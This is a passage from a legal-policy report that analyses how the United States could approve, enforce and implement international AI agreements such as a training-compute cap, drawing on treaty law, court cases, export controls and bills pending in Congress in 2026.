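The best chance for a ruling came when the United Steelworkers and the Made in the USA Foundation sued to have NAFTA declared void. The foundation's chairman, Joel Joseph, asked in the Los Angeles Times (1999), "What's the purpose of a treaty clause if you don't have to follow it?" Robert Propst, a federal judge in Alabama, ruled against them. He held that even if NAFTA was a treaty in the constitutional sense, the Treaty Clause was not the only way to approve a commercial agreement.

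The appeals court threw out that ruling without deciding whether it was correct. Judge Betty Fletcher, writing in *Made in the USA Foundation v. United States* (2001), agreed that the challengers had standing, the legal right to bring the case, because they had plausibly alleged lost jobs and lower wages and a judge could order officials below the president to stop applying NAFTA. But she held that the case raised a "political question", a constitutional issue that judges leave to the elected branches.

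Her first main reason was that the Constitution assigns foreign affairs and foreign commerce to the president and Congress, and does not define "treaties" or make the Senate's procedure exclusive. Her second was that judges would have had no workable standard. The challengers proposed requiring treaties only for important agreements, which would have left judges to decide how important each agreement was. In 1978 the Supreme Court had acknowledged that the founders' distinctions between a "treaty", an "agreement" and a "compact" were soon lost.

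The steelworkers appealed to the Supreme Court. The Justice Department opposed them in *United Steelworkers v. USA*, and the justices declined to hear the case (Congressional Research Service, 2008). The appeals court had also vacated Propst's decision, so nobody can cite that decision as binding precedent for approving international agreements through both houses of Congress.

A challenge to an AI agreement might get further in court, because Fletcher limited her ruling to commercial agreements and said that some other agreements may well need the Senate's consent. The Supreme Court has also narrowed the political question doctrine since then. In *Zivotofsky v. Clinton* (2012), it told lower courts to decide whether a statute on passports was constitutional, even though the statute touched on the status of Jerusalem.

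The most likely challenger would be a developer that the government had fined for an illegal training run. It could easily show injury, and it might argue that if the agreement was invalid, the domestic ban was too. In the NAFTA case, the government claimed that the implementing act would remain valid as an ordinary law even if the agreement was invalid. Fletcher called this a "red herring", because Congress had designed the two to operate together and several of the act's provisions depended on the agreement.

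Congress could prevent that problem by writing the training limit as a rule that applies whether or not the agreement is in force. A court could then uphold a fine without deciding how Congress should have approved the agreement. But many members would vote for a limit on American companies only if it lapsed when China was no longer bound.

A successful constitutional challenge to an agreement would not necessarily release the United States from its obligations to other countries. Fletcher noted that U.S. obligations to Mexico and Canada would arguably remain even if she declared NAFTA unconstitutional.

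### What senators can do if a president goes around them

The Senate still votes on a congressional-executive agreement, and 41 senators can block a contested bill. The Office of Legal Counsel relied on this in 1994. It argued that senators could have refused to use such agreements for trade if they thought the agreements took away their powers, and that senators had not refused.

That argument does not account for whom the two-thirds rule protects. The NAFTA challengers argued that the founders adopted the rule to stop national majorities from binding minority interests to agreements they opposed. When 60 senators agree to treat a pact as a bill, up to 40 others may object, and 34 of them could have defeated it as a treaty. The majority's willingness to give up the minority's veto is therefore weak evidence that the Constitution allows the pact to pass as a bill.

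Senators have less control when a president acts without either house. In 1969 the Senate adopted the nonbinding National Commitments Resolution, which declared that no significant foreign commitment should be made without affirmative action by both the legislative and executive branches. A U.S. Senate hearing record from the 1970s describes it as the first legislative milestone after the Vietnam War changed members' view of their role.

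Bargaining works better, though not always. In 1996 Congress considered a bill requiring any substantive change to the ABM Treaty to go through the Senate as a treaty. The next year, before consenting to changes in the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, senators required President Clinton to certify that he would submit an agreement adding former Soviet states to the ABM Treaty. Clinton certified that he would, but never submitted the agreement.

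Individual senators probably could not sue to require that the limits go to the Senate as a treaty. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), the Supreme Court held that members of Congress generally lack standing to challenge a law for reducing their institution's power. In practice, senators can put pressure on a president by opposing funding, nominations and other measures the president wants passed.

### Arms control, where the Senate's claim is strongest

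The Senate's claim over arms limits goes back to 1817, when the United States and Britain exchanged notes limiting each other to a few small warships on the Great Lakes. President Monroe was unsure whether the Rush-Bagot Agreement needed the Senate's consent, even though he had debated the Treaty Clause at Virginia's ratifying convention thirty years earlier. The British wanted to be sure the agreement was binding. Monroe put the question to the Senate in April 1818, and it consented without comment.

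In an essay republished by the Tenth Amendment Center, an originalist legal blogger cites Rush-Bagot as evidence that long-term military agreements need the Senate's approval, but accepts that a president can arrange a ceasefire alone because it is temporary. Rush-Bagot is a good precedent against a president signing a training cap without consulting anyone. It is weaker evidence against having both houses of Congress approve the cap instead, because Monroe was only choosing between acting alone and asking the Senate.

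Both houses of Congress approved Nixon's Interim Agreement of 1972, but later presidents have sent major nuclear agreements to the Senate as treaties. Senators insisted on a treaty for its successor, SALT II, in 1979. Since 1991, when consenting to arms-control treaties, they have routinely declared that significant limits on American forces or weapons should come to them only as treaties. A 1999 Senate report criticised officials for their "mistaken belief" that both houses could approve militarily important accords by simple majority.

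Those declarations state what senators intend. They do not bind the House or the president, and a later Senate can pass a joint resolution anyway. Congress has also enacted a different rule. Subsection (b) of the U.S. Code's *22 U.S.C. § 2573*, which descends from the 1961 act that Nixon followed, has three parts:

- It applies to any action "pursuant to this chapter or any other Act" that would obligate the country "to reduce or limit the Armed Forces or armaments of the United States".
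- The reduction or limit must operate "in a militarily significant manner".
- Officials may take such action only under the president's treaty-making power, or with authority from "further affirmative legislation by the Congress".

The statute therefore allows approval either by the Senate as a treaty or by both houses, while the Senate's declarations accept only the treaty route. Ackerman and Hathaway relied on the statute in *How to swing arms control* (Los Angeles Times, 2010), where they urged President Obama to send New START to both houses because they doubted he could find 67 votes in the Senate. He sent it to the Senate as a treaty and won its consent. They wrote that the statute lets the president choose the route, but subsection (b) lists the two options without specifying who chooses.

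If Tribe is right that the Constitution requires some agreements to be treaties, Congress cannot exempt them by statute. But the Senate itself voted for the statutory rule, and lawyers who give weight to the branches' shared practice can cite that vote along with the one in 1972.

The Office of Legal Counsel came close to endorsing the two-house route for arms control in *Validity of Congressional-Executive Agreements that Substantially Modify the United States' Obligations* (1996), which responded to the dispute over the ABM Treaty. It reasoned that the parties to a treaty can always agree to change it, and that a president authorised by Congress acts at the height of presidential power. Congress can therefore authorise a president to change a treaty substantially, "including an arms control treaty", without the Senate's separate consent. The opinion dealt with changes to existing treaties,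 but its reasoning would be hard to limit to them. However, it is the work of the president's lawyers, and senators have never accepted it.

For AI, the words "further affirmative legislation" may be the most important in the statute, because they mean a president could not approve an arms limit by citing an old, general law, such as the 1978 act on science and technology agreements. The opening words may leave a gap because they cover only action taken under a statute, so a president's lawyers might argue that an agreement resting on Article II alone falls outside them. A court could answer that Congress had made its will clear enough to put the president's power at what Jackson called its "lowest ebb".

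### Does a training cap limit "armaments"?

A lawyer arguing that this statute does not cover a training cap would start with the ordinary meaning of "armaments." Armaments are weapons, and a model that writes software and answers medical questions is not a weapon, even if a soldier can use it. The phrase "armaments of the United States" most naturally describes what the government owns, whereas a training cap would mostly restrict private companies. Congress has also treated civilian technology with military uses as a separate subject. For example, nuclear cooperation agreements deal with material that could go into a bomb, yet they take effect under the Atomic Energy Act without a two-thirds vote.

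The opposing lawyer would begin with MIRI's draft, in which each government also promises not to conduct large training runs itself. The Defense Department could not train a model above 10^24 FLOP for cyberattacks, intelligence or choosing targets. The promise would restrict what the armed forces could build even though companies conduct most runs.

Arms-control history also supports this side. Presidents have sent nuclear test bans to the Senate as treaties. A test ban limits an activity that a country needs to develop new warheads, as a training cap would for AI, rather than the number of warheads it owns. The Chemical Weapons Convention, another treaty, subjects civilian chemical plants to declarations and inspections. Seventeen senators have cited US-Soviet nuclear agreements as a model for a deal on AI, which makes it awkward for supporters to deny the resemblance.

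A strict cap would probably restrict the armed forces "in a militarily significant manner." They could keep their existing models, but they could not train successors at the same scale, and any larger model would need an exception from an international body. A much higher cap, above anything the military planned to train, might not be militarily significant.

A cap on AI training would probably fall outside the statute if it covered only private training, but probably within it if it also covered military training. Negotiators could exempt the armed forces, but then either country could move its largest training runs to a military base, where inspectors would have no right to look. A cap strict enough to satisfy people who worry about cheating is therefore likely to count as a limit on armaments.

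Even so, the statute would require Congress to approve the cap specifically, not a treaty, and the cap would need new legislation anyway to bind American companies. The label matters more politically, because it would give senators who already oppose the cap a principled reason to vote against a bill.

### Choosing a form for the three sample agreements

In practice, State Department lawyers recommend which form an agreement should take, using a procedure that began with a 1955 memo called Circular 175. Each request to negotiate or sign comes with a legal memorandum. If the choice of form raises a serious question, the lawyers consult colleagues and, where appropriate, congressional leaders. If they cannot resolve it, the secretary of state decides. The State Department's *Negotiation and Conclusion* (2006) lists eight factors for the lawyers to weigh. The table applies these factors to the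 sample agreements, assuming that the testing agreement is compulsory for developers and that the training cap covers military runs.

| Factor | Hotline agreement | Testing agreement | Training-cap agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments or risks for the whole nation | Small | Moderate | Very large |
| Intended effect on state laws | None | Possible, if it replaces state testing rules | Likely, if states allow larger runs |
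| Can work without new legislation | Yes | No | No |
| Past US practice | Executive agreements | Mixed; statutes for trade rules | Mostly treaties for arms control |
| Preference of Congress | None stated | None stated | Senate has asked for treaties on arms limits |
| Formality desired | Low | Moderate | High |
| Duration and urgency | Routine; quick to conclude | Needs regular updating | Long-lasting, unless written for a short term |
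| General international practice | Notes or memoranda | Varies | Formal, ratified agreements |

The list has no scoring system. Tribe applied it to the World Trade Organization agreements and found that only four of the eight factors favoured a treaty, a result the Office of Legal Counsel called inconclusive. The office added that the factors are policy considerations, not constitutional tests. Congress's preference is only one factor, as the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* notes, so officials may consider the Senate's declarations and still choose another form.

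The next table combines the factors with the constitutional arguments. "Safe" means a challenge to the form would probably fail, "arguable" means serious lawyers would disagree, and "weak" means the president would probably lose if a court reached the question.

| Agreement | Treaty | Approval by both houses | President alone | Non-binding promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
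| Testing | Safe | Safe | Weak now; arguable if Congress first requires testing at home | Safe, but cannot compel developers |
| Training cap | Safe | Arguable, with the better case in favour | Weak | Safe as a promise, but cannot stop private training |

According to the State Department, the president and the Senate can make a treaty on any subject "genuinely of concern in foreign relations", as long as the treaty does not violate the Constitution. All three agreements meet that description.

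Having both houses approve the testing agreement is legally safe because the agreement, like NAFTA, would regulate companies that trade across borders. The main threat is Tribe's theory that some agreements must go to the Senate as treaties, but a court that followed Fletcher would not rule on it. A president who acted alone would be in a weaker legal position, because a developer forced to take part could rely on *Medellín*.

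The training cap is the hardest case to decide. Nixon's 1972 agreement, the wording of section 2573(b) and Congress's power over commerce all support approval by both houses. Rush-Bagot, decades of arms-control treaties and the Senate's own repeated declarations support sending the cap to the Senate as a treaty. The case for a statute would be stronger if the cap covered only private companies. A president with 67 Senate votes could avoid the dispute by seeking a treaty. Otherwise, approval by both houses would be lawful on most views, though opponents would have a respectable constitutional objection.

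### "Treaty" or "international agreement"?

People who campaign for limits on AI disagree about what to call them. Some avoid "treaty" because it has a specific meaning that speakers often don't intend. Others reply that the word has several meanings, since international law uses it more broadly than the Constitution does. They object more to "international agreement", the phrase in MIRI's title, because it suggests that a president could impose a ban without Congress. They expect that if a president tried, companies would sue and the Supreme Court would refuse to enforce the ban. They advise people lobbying for limits to learn the term "congressional-executive agreement" so they can tell an expert what they want.

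Their legal prediction is sound, since *Medellín* would be a serious obstacle to a ban that rested on the president's authority alone. But MIRI's phrase is useful in a draft meant for several countries, each with its own approval procedure. It is less useful in Washington, because a senator who hears "treaty" will think of 67 votes, and one who hears "agreement" may not know whether Congress gets a vote.

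Anyone drafting a bill needs to use the word "treaty" more carefully than a campaigner does. In *Weinberger v. Rossi* (1982), the Supreme Court considered a law that banned hiring discrimination at overseas military bases except where a "treaty" permitted it. The Court read that word to include executive agreements that the Senate had never approved. If Congress told the president to seek an AI "treaty" without defining the term, officials could cite that case to justify an executive agreement made without the Senate's approval.

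## Would an AI agreement bind American companies without a new statute?

The hotline agreement needs no new statute, because it places duties only on officials. The testing agreement and the training cap would require companies to change what they do, and an American court would almost certainly need an act of Congress before it ordered a company to comply. Presidents can use some older statutes, and in June 2026 the Trump administration used one to restrict two of the country's most capable models. But those statutes mostly deal with exports, foreign threats and military supply, and a training run can take place entirely inside the United States for civilian customers.

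### A promise no American court would enforce

The leading case on self-execution is the US Supreme Court's *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). Texas courts had refused to reconsider José Medellín's death sentence, despite a ruling by the International Court of Justice (ICJ), because he had raised the consular treaty too late under state procedure. Medellín argued that the ICJ's ruling already bound state courts, because the United States had agreed by treaty to let the ICJ decide such disputes and the Supremacy Clause makes treaties the law of the land.

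Nobody in the case disputed that the United States had an international obligation to comply. Chief Justice John Roberts looked to the text of the treaties to decide whether they also made the ICJ's ruling law inside the country. In the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with ICJ decisions. Roberts read this as a promise that governments would act later, not as an instruction to judges. If a country ignores a ruling, the Charter gives its opponent only one remedy, an appeal to the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto. Roberts reasoned that the veto would serve no purpose if American courts had to enforce every ruling automatically. Medellín and his supporters also could not name any country whose courts treated ICJ judgments as binding.

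A treaty can still be self-executing if the president and the Senate write it that way. Roberts pointed to two old cases about Spanish land grants. Under the English text of an 1819 treaty, the grants "shall be ratified and confirmed", which the Court read in 1829 as a promise that Congress would pass laws confirming them. Four years later the justices saw the Spanish text, which confirmed the grants "by force of the instrument itself", and applied the treaty directly.

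Justice Stephen Breyer and two colleagues dissented. They thought the majority put far too much weight on whether a treaty's text addresses self-execution, and worried that the decision cast doubt on about 70 other treaties with similar terms for sending disputes to the ICJ. The majority replied that ICJ rulings under those treaties would remain international obligations and that Congress could give them domestic force. Congress had not done so when Texas executed Medellín in August 2008. The following January, the ICJ found that the United States had breached the court's order to prevent the execution.

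In MIRI's draft, governments promise "to not permit" large training runs. Like "undertakes to comply", this wording leaves governments to choose how to keep the promise, so a court would probably find that it is not self-executing.

Negotiators could instead write a direct prohibition, such as "no person may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP". The attorney general might then ask a judge to stop an illegal run without waiting for Congress. There is some precedent in *Sanitary District v. United States* (1925), where the Supreme Court held that the attorney general needed no statute to sue to stop Chicago from drawing too much water from Lake Michigan, a suit brought partly to meet treaty obligations. But the Senate often declares a treaty not self-executing when it consents, and senators nervous about a training cap would have good reason to do so.

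A president could not make a non-self-executing treaty binding on companies by decree. According to Roberts, the Senate consents to such a treaty on the understanding that it will have no domestic effect of its own. A president who tries to give it that effect acts against the Senate's implied will, which puts presidential power in the weakest of the Youngstown categories. Ratifying the training cap would therefore give the president no new authority over companies. Roberts left presidents free to comply by other lawful means, including powers Congress has already given them.

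### Crimes and spending

Even a self-executing treaty could not make conduct a federal crime by itself. In *United States v. Hudson and Goodwin* (1812), the Supreme Court rejected a prosecution of two Connecticut newspapermen for libelling the president and Congress, because Congress had never made that a federal crime. Federal courts can punish conduct only after Congress has prohibited it and set a penalty. Lawyers generally apply the same rule to treaties, since otherwise a president and two thirds of the Senate could create crimes without the House.

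Spending needs a statute too, because the Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only "in Consequence of Appropriations made by Law". Congress may not approve the money until long after a treaty is made. In April 1867 the Senate consented to the treaty to buy Alaska, and Russia handed over the territory that October, but the House did not vote for the $7.2 million price until July 1868. Officials could probably run an AI hotline from existing budgets, but a training cap would need inspectors, technical staff and a contribution to the international body, and Congress could undermine the cap by refusing to fund them.

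### How the chemical weapons ban became a federal crime

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest model for the training cap, because it bans both private and government conduct. The US Supreme Court explained in *Bond v. United States* (2014) that the convention is not self-executing. Each country must prohibit people under its jurisdiction from doing what the convention forbids its government to do, and that duty includes "enacting penal legislation".

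The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, but Congress did not pass the implementing act until 1998. In the meantime the country was bound by the convention, but the convention created no new federal crime. The act appeared near the end of a spending bill of more than 900 pages, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States*. Its central provision, section 229, makes it a crime for any person to knowingly develop, acquire, possess or use a chemical weapon. Congress copied the convention's broad definitions almost word for word, so a "toxic chemical" is any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm. The penalty is imprisonment for any number of years, or life imprisonment or death if a victim dies.

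Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, discovered in 2006 that her husband had fathered a child with her closest friend, Myrlinda Haynes. Bond stole an arsenic-based chemical from her employer and bought another toxic chemical online. At least 24 times, she spread them on Haynes's car door, mailbox and doorknob, hoping to give her a rash. Haynes nearly always noticed, and her only injury was a small burn on her thumb. The local police did nothing, but postal inspectors filmed Bond at the mailbox. Federal prosecutors charged her with stealing mail and with possessing and using a chemical weapon. She pleaded guilty but kept her right to appeal, and a judge sentenced her to six years in prison.

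All nine justices agreed that the chemical weapons conviction could not stand. Roberts, writing for six of them, accepted that the definitions might literally cover what Bond did, but they would also cover a parent who thought of poisoning a goldfish with vinegar. States normally punish local assaults, so the Court would not assume that Congress had taken over that job without a clear statement. Roberts found no such statement in section 229 and read "chemical weapon" closer to its ordinary meaning. Justice Antonin Scalia thought that the statute plainly covered Bond and that Roberts was rewriting it.

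Judges developed this clear statement rule for purely domestic laws. As Curtis Bradley points out in *Bond, Clear Statement Requirements, and Political Process* (2014), the Court extended it in *Bond* to laws that implement treaties. Congress therefore can't count on a court to read an AI statute broadly just because it implements a treaty.

A training cap should survive this kind of reading better than section 229 did. States have not traditionally regulated the size of training runs, and a limit of 10^24 FLOP leaves less room for argument than "toxic chemical". The risk is in the surrounding definitions. If Congress banned work on any AI system "capable of causing serious harm", the ban might cover a student's small model, and a judge could narrow it in ways nobody had planned. If Congress wanted the cap to displace state AI laws, it would also need to say so clearly.

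### Can a treaty give Congress more power?

The Constitution gives Congress a list of powers and leaves the rest to the states. Bond argued that none of the listed powers allowed Congress to punish her. The lower court had relied on *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the migratory birds case, to reject that argument, and she asked the justices to limit or overrule *Holland*.

Lower courts struck down the first bird law because they thought the subject belonged to the states. The United States then made a treaty with Britain, acting for Canada, to protect the birds, and Congress passed a new law to carry it out. Missouri sued, arguing that a treaty could not give Congress a power it otherwise lacked. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes disagreed, reasoning that the Constitution gives the federal government the power to make treaties and lets Congress pass laws that are "necessary and proper" for using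 the government's powers, so if the treaty was valid, the statute was too. He added that the birds crossed state and national borders, so no state could protect them alone.

The majority in *Bond* did not revisit the reasoning in *Holland*, but three justices attacked it. Antonin Scalia argued that the power to make treaties does not include the power to carry them out, so Congress must find its authority to implement them elsewhere in the Constitution. Clarence Thomas would have limited treaties to dealings with other nations, and Samuel Alito to matters of "legitimate international concern". *Holland* remains the law, though a future majority could narrow it.

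The dispute probably doesn't matter for commercial AI, because Congress can regulate interstate and foreign commerce with or without a treaty. Frontier developers buy chips from abroad, use data centres in several states and sell to customers across the country. The question arose in *Bond* only because government lawyers had told the trial court that they were not relying on the commerce power, and lawyers defending an AI statute would have no reason to do the same.

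The Supreme Court has also let Congress regulate much smaller activities. In 1942 it upheld a limit on wheat that an Ohio farmer grew partly for his own animals, and in 2005 it upheld a ban on home-grown marijuana for personal medical use, because many people doing the same thing could together affect a national market. By that reasoning, Congress could probably apply a cap even to a charity that trained a large model for its own research and never sold it. The Court has not let Congress use its commerce power to regulate noneconomic activity, such as carrying a gun near a school, or to make people buy health insurance, but a training cap does neither of these things.

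Congress would face some limits whichever power it used. It cannot order state legislatures or state police to enforce a federal programme, so it would need federal officials to enforce the cap. A treaty cannot override individual rights either. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the Court refused to let an agreement with Britain deprive American civilians on military bases of a jury trial. A developer might argue that the First Amendment protects writing and running training code as speech, and a treaty would not defeat that argument.

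### What a president could enforce today

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It required the company to get a licence before its Mythos and Fable models were exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country to a foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), officials acted after a company reported that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards and could use the models to find and exploit software flaws.

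Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported. Two weeks later Lutnick exempted selected "trusted partners" from the rule for Mythos 5. On June 30 he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, ending what Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) called an 18-day standoff.

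As authority, Lutnick cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited a department regulation that lets officials tell a company it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

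Mayer Brown found both uses novel, for several reasons. The department had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had advised companies that letting a customer use software remotely is not an export. Members of Congress had proposed a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests they thought it lacked that power. The military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but the order covered foreigners from every country. A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order cancelled, arguing among other things that it went beyond the statute.

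Commerce's letters to individual exporters are otherwise fairly routine. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted that officials had often used them to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The department does not publish these letters, so other developers can't easily learn what would put them under the same restriction.

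Export controls could not prohibit a purely domestic training run. If American citizens train a model in Texas and don't share it with any foreigners, they have exported nothing. The controls could still make the run impractical, because sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee counts as an export and AI companies employ many foreign researchers. They could also cut the developer off from foreign customers. But if a president used the controls this way to enforce a cap, a court might well object that a law about who receives technology was being used to limit how much computing went into it.

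The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 gives presidents broader powers, but only after they declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mainly from outside the United States. They may then regulate, block or prohibit many kinds of transactions, provided the transactions involve property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest.

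President Trump used this act in 2025 to impose tariffs on imports from nearly every country. The US Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that the act did not authorise them. The majority reasoned that a tariff is a tax, that the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and that the words "regulate" and "importation" in the act do not give the president that power. No earlier president had used the act for tariffs in its almost fifty years.

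The decision does not directly rule out a training ban, because a ban is not a tax and the act expressly lets a president "prohibit" transactions. But three of the six justices in the majority also invoked the major questions doctrine, saying that a president needs clear authorisation from Congress to claim a power of such economic importance, even in an emergency or in foreign affairs. Justice Elena Kagan and two others reached the same result by reading the statute in the ordinary way, so no majority endorsed that argument. Del Terzo (2026) concluded in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources* that the doctrine's future is far from settled.

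A more basic obstacle is that a purely domestic training run has no foreign party. If a foreign company had rented the cluster or part-owned the model, a president might be able to block the run under the act. A more natural use of the act was in Treasury rules that took effect in January 2025, which barred American investment in certain Chinese developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A president could not easily use the same power against an American developer with American owners, and would also struggle to argue that the threat came mainly from abroad.

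The Defense Production Act of 1950 does apply to purely domestic companies. Congress passed it during the Korean War to help presidents get military supplies quickly. It lets a president collect information about industry, direct materials and facilities to defence needs, and make companies put defence orders first. President Biden relied on it in a 2023 order to require companies to report large training runs. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

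A future president could try the same approach for the training cap's reporting rules, although critics of Biden's order thought it stretched a law about military supply. A ban would be harder to justify, because the act was meant to produce more of what the military needs, not to stop companies from making something. Government lawyers might argue that a president can keep scarce chips from a training run by sending them to defence work, but the act allows control of the civilian market only under strict conditions, including a finding that the material is scarce and essential to national defence. Even if a court accepted the argument, the maximum penalty for wilfully breaking such an order would be a $10,000 fine and a year in prison, and a large developer could easily pay the fine.

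Otherwise, presidents have to rely on persuasion. In September 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies signed an accord with Trump that includes safety checks by internal and external auditors. The accord is voluntary, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), so a company could ignore it without breaking the law.

### Which bills would supply the missing power?

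Several bills would give the government direct authority over AI developers, but none had become law by December 4, 2026. A few months earlier, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of those eleven bills had reached the House floor.

The FRONTIER Act is the most developed bill. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in July with four colleagues from both parties (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). According to a commentator's newsletter, Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, that version would require large developers to publish safety plans and undergo yearly audits. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in recent AI spending would also have to hire assessors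 licensed by the Commerce Department. The government could impose emergency restrictions to prevent an imminent catastrophe.

Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares her new version with two proposals from early December, the SAFE AI Act draft and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The AI Kill Switch Act would instead give emergency powers to the Department of Homeland Security, according to *Legislation to control AI is promising* (Kyler, 2026).

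| Bill | Status on December 4, 2026 | Main power over developers | Could it enforce the training cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House in July; since revised | Block dangerous models, but set no binding federal safety standards | Only for runs that officials judged dangerous |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in the House | Require shutdown systems; order a slowdown or shutdown if a model threatens catastrophe | Only in an emergency |
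| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, not yet introduced | Put government evaluators inside companies; limit how fast capabilities grow | Possibly, if officials could set the limit in FLOP |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate | Require approval before a developer releases an advanced model | Not directly, because it controls release |

The FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act draft and the MONITOR Act would each create a regulator to set up evaluations of advanced AI, which is a large part of what the testing agreement needs. The bills fit the training cap less well, partly because officials might have to prove that a model is dangerous. The cap makes a run of 10^25 FLOP illegal whether or not the resulting model would be dangerous, while the Kill Switch Act would first require evidence that a model threatened catastrophic harm, and a developer could contest that evidence.

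The SAFE AI Act draft comes closest, since its limit on how fast capabilities grow could work as a training limit. But Hashim and colleagues report that most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so a president could not rely on it to promise quick compliance. Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a stricter bill than any of these. According to Kyler, it would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had safeguards in place. Enforcing that pause would probably go beyond what the training cap requires.

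Congress could also add one section to any of these bills to make it illegal to train a model above the limit set by an AI agreement that Congress or the Senate had approved. The domestic law would then be ready when the agreement took effect, as the refrigerant law was for the Kigali Amendment.

This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not passed will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then hold at least 259 House seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That is a comfortable majority, but if every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. The Associated Press reports that Trump has bristled at anything that might hold the industry back. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) saw openings for bipartisan bills but considered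 their scope and timing uncertain.

### From a signature to an order against one company

Suppose a developer in Texas plans a training run of 10^25 FLOP, ten times the limit in the training-cap agreement. Before a judge could order it to stop, the government would have to go through roughly these stages:

1. The president signs the agreement. The United States should now avoid defeating its purpose, but the company has no new duties.
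2. Two thirds of the senators present consent, the president ratifies, and the agreement takes effect. If the company trains its model now, the United States is in breach, but the company has broken no law.
3. Congress passes an implementing act. It bans runs above 10^24 FLOP, defines how to count them, sets civil and criminal penalties, names an agency to enforce the ban and pays for its staff. If both houses are approving the agreement instead of the Senate alone, they can do this and the previous step in one bill.
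4. The agency writes detailed rules, for example on whether several smaller runs count as one. It normally has to publish a draft and consider comments, which can take a year or more.
5. The company reports its plan, or inspectors or a whistleblower discover it. The agency orders the company to stop and gives it a chance to respond.
6. If the company refuses, government lawyers ask a federal judge for an injunction. The judge checks that the act covers the run and hears any constitutional objections. A company that disobeys the injunction is in contempt of court, and prosecutors can separately charge anyone who knowingly broke the act.

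At the last stage, the judge would enforce the statute and the agency's rules. The agreement would matter mainly as evidence of what Congress meant.

Even with all the laws in place, a company could finish an illegal training run before a court ruled on it. At the speed assumed in MIRI's draft, 16,000 H100 chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in about a week. Congress would therefore need to require notice well before a run starts, and let the agency issue temporary orders that take effect at once, with a court hearing soon afterwards. An order to stop training would not remove the weights of an illegally trained model from the company's servers, so the act would also need to let a court order the company to hand them over or destroy them.

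## Could an international body inspect American data centers and change the limits?

The training-cap agreement would let an international body change the limits after the United States had accepted them, and let foreign inspectors ask to enter private buildings. Both features, which are in MIRI's draft, raise constitutional problems whichever way the United States approves the agreement.

### Who could change the cap

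Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China are the first members of an executive council, which appoints a director-general to run a technical body. That body proposes changes to the compute thresholds, keeps a list of approved training methods and can order a developer to pause a training run that shows worrying capabilities. The council can act only if both countries agree, and either can veto the technical body's decisions.

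In an emergency, when waiting would pose a security risk, the director-general can change a threshold immediately, and the change lasts 30 days unless the council extends it. The draft is unclear on whether a member can veto the change during those 30 days. If a member cannot, one official who does not work for the United States could lower the cap on American companies from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP for a month.

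Another MIRI draft, on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives the United States less protection. Its 15-member council consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries. If the members cannot agree on a change within 24 hours, a majority of those voting decides. A quorum is ten members, so if only ten voted, six countries could tighten the cap over an American objection.

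### The methyl bromide case

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a similar arrangement in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006). In 1997 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed that by 2005 developed countries would stop producing and consuming methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. They allowed exemptions for "critical uses", which they would settle at later meetings.

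The United States asked for about 10,000 metric tons for sixteen uses. After a deadlock in 2003, the parties allowed it 8,942 tons, of which up to 7,659 could be newly produced and the rest had to come from stockpiles. They agreed that countries should permit new production only if existing stocks were not enough. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then permitted the full 7,659 tons, although the American stockpile seems to have been at least as large as the whole allowance.

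The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued. The Clean Air Act let the EPA grant exemptions only to the extent that they were "consistent with the Montreal Protocol", and the group argued that they also had to be consistent with the parties' later decisions. The court ruled for the EPA. Judge Raymond Randolph wrote that the decisions were not "law" under the act and that federal courts could not enforce them. He reasoned that the parties had only agreed to make further agreements later, and that nothing in the protocol's text suggested those agreements would bind American courts.

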